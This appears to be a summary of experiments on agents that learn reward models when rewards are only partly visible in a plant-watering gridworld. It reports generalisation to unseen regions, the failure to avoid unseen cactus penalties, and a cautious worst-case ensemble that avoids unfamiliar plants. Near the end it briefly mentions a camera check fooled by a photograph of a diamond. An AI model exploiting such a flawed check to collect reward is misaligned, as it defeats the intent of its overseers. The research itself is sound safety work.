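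In the first experiment, agents could pay 0.2 to see their reward at any step. The agent with a reward model learned the task and then stopped paying. An agent that counted missing rewards as 0 kept paying all the time.

In the second, rewards were visible only in the left half of the room. This problem is formally unsolvable, because the agent has no evidence that it should water plants on the right. The agent still watered them correctly, and the reward model's error was almost the same in both halves, with a ratio of 1.004. The network had extended the rule from the left half to the right. The observations also fit other rules, so the network's own tendencies determined which one it learned.

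The third experiment put four cacti in the right half, where watering a cactus gives a reward of −1. The agent could see that the cacti looked different from the plants, but it never saw the penalty, and it watered cacti about as often as ordinary plants. The ratio of the errors rose to more than two billion. The ratio is so large mainly because the model was almost perfect in the left half, since predicting +1 for a cactus when the truth is −1 gives a squared error of only 4.

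A cautious agent did better than one with a single reward model when it met unfamiliar plants. In the final experiment, the agent could see the effect of watering cacti, but the right half also contained new kinds of plants. The researchers trained 500 reward models from different random starting weights, then chose a policy by repeatedly sampling 10 of the models and improving the policy's result under the worst one. The agent with a single reward model watered one new kind of plant about four times per episode. The cautious agent watered it about 19% as often and still watered ordinary plants at least as much.

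Caution works in this environment because leaving an unfamiliar plant unwatered carries no penalty. In a greenhouse full of unfamiliar seedlings, the same policy might let them die. The reward model also assumes that every visible reward is correct, so a camera check that rewards a photograph of a diamond would train it incorrectly. Mohammedalamen and Bowling leave false rewards to future work.
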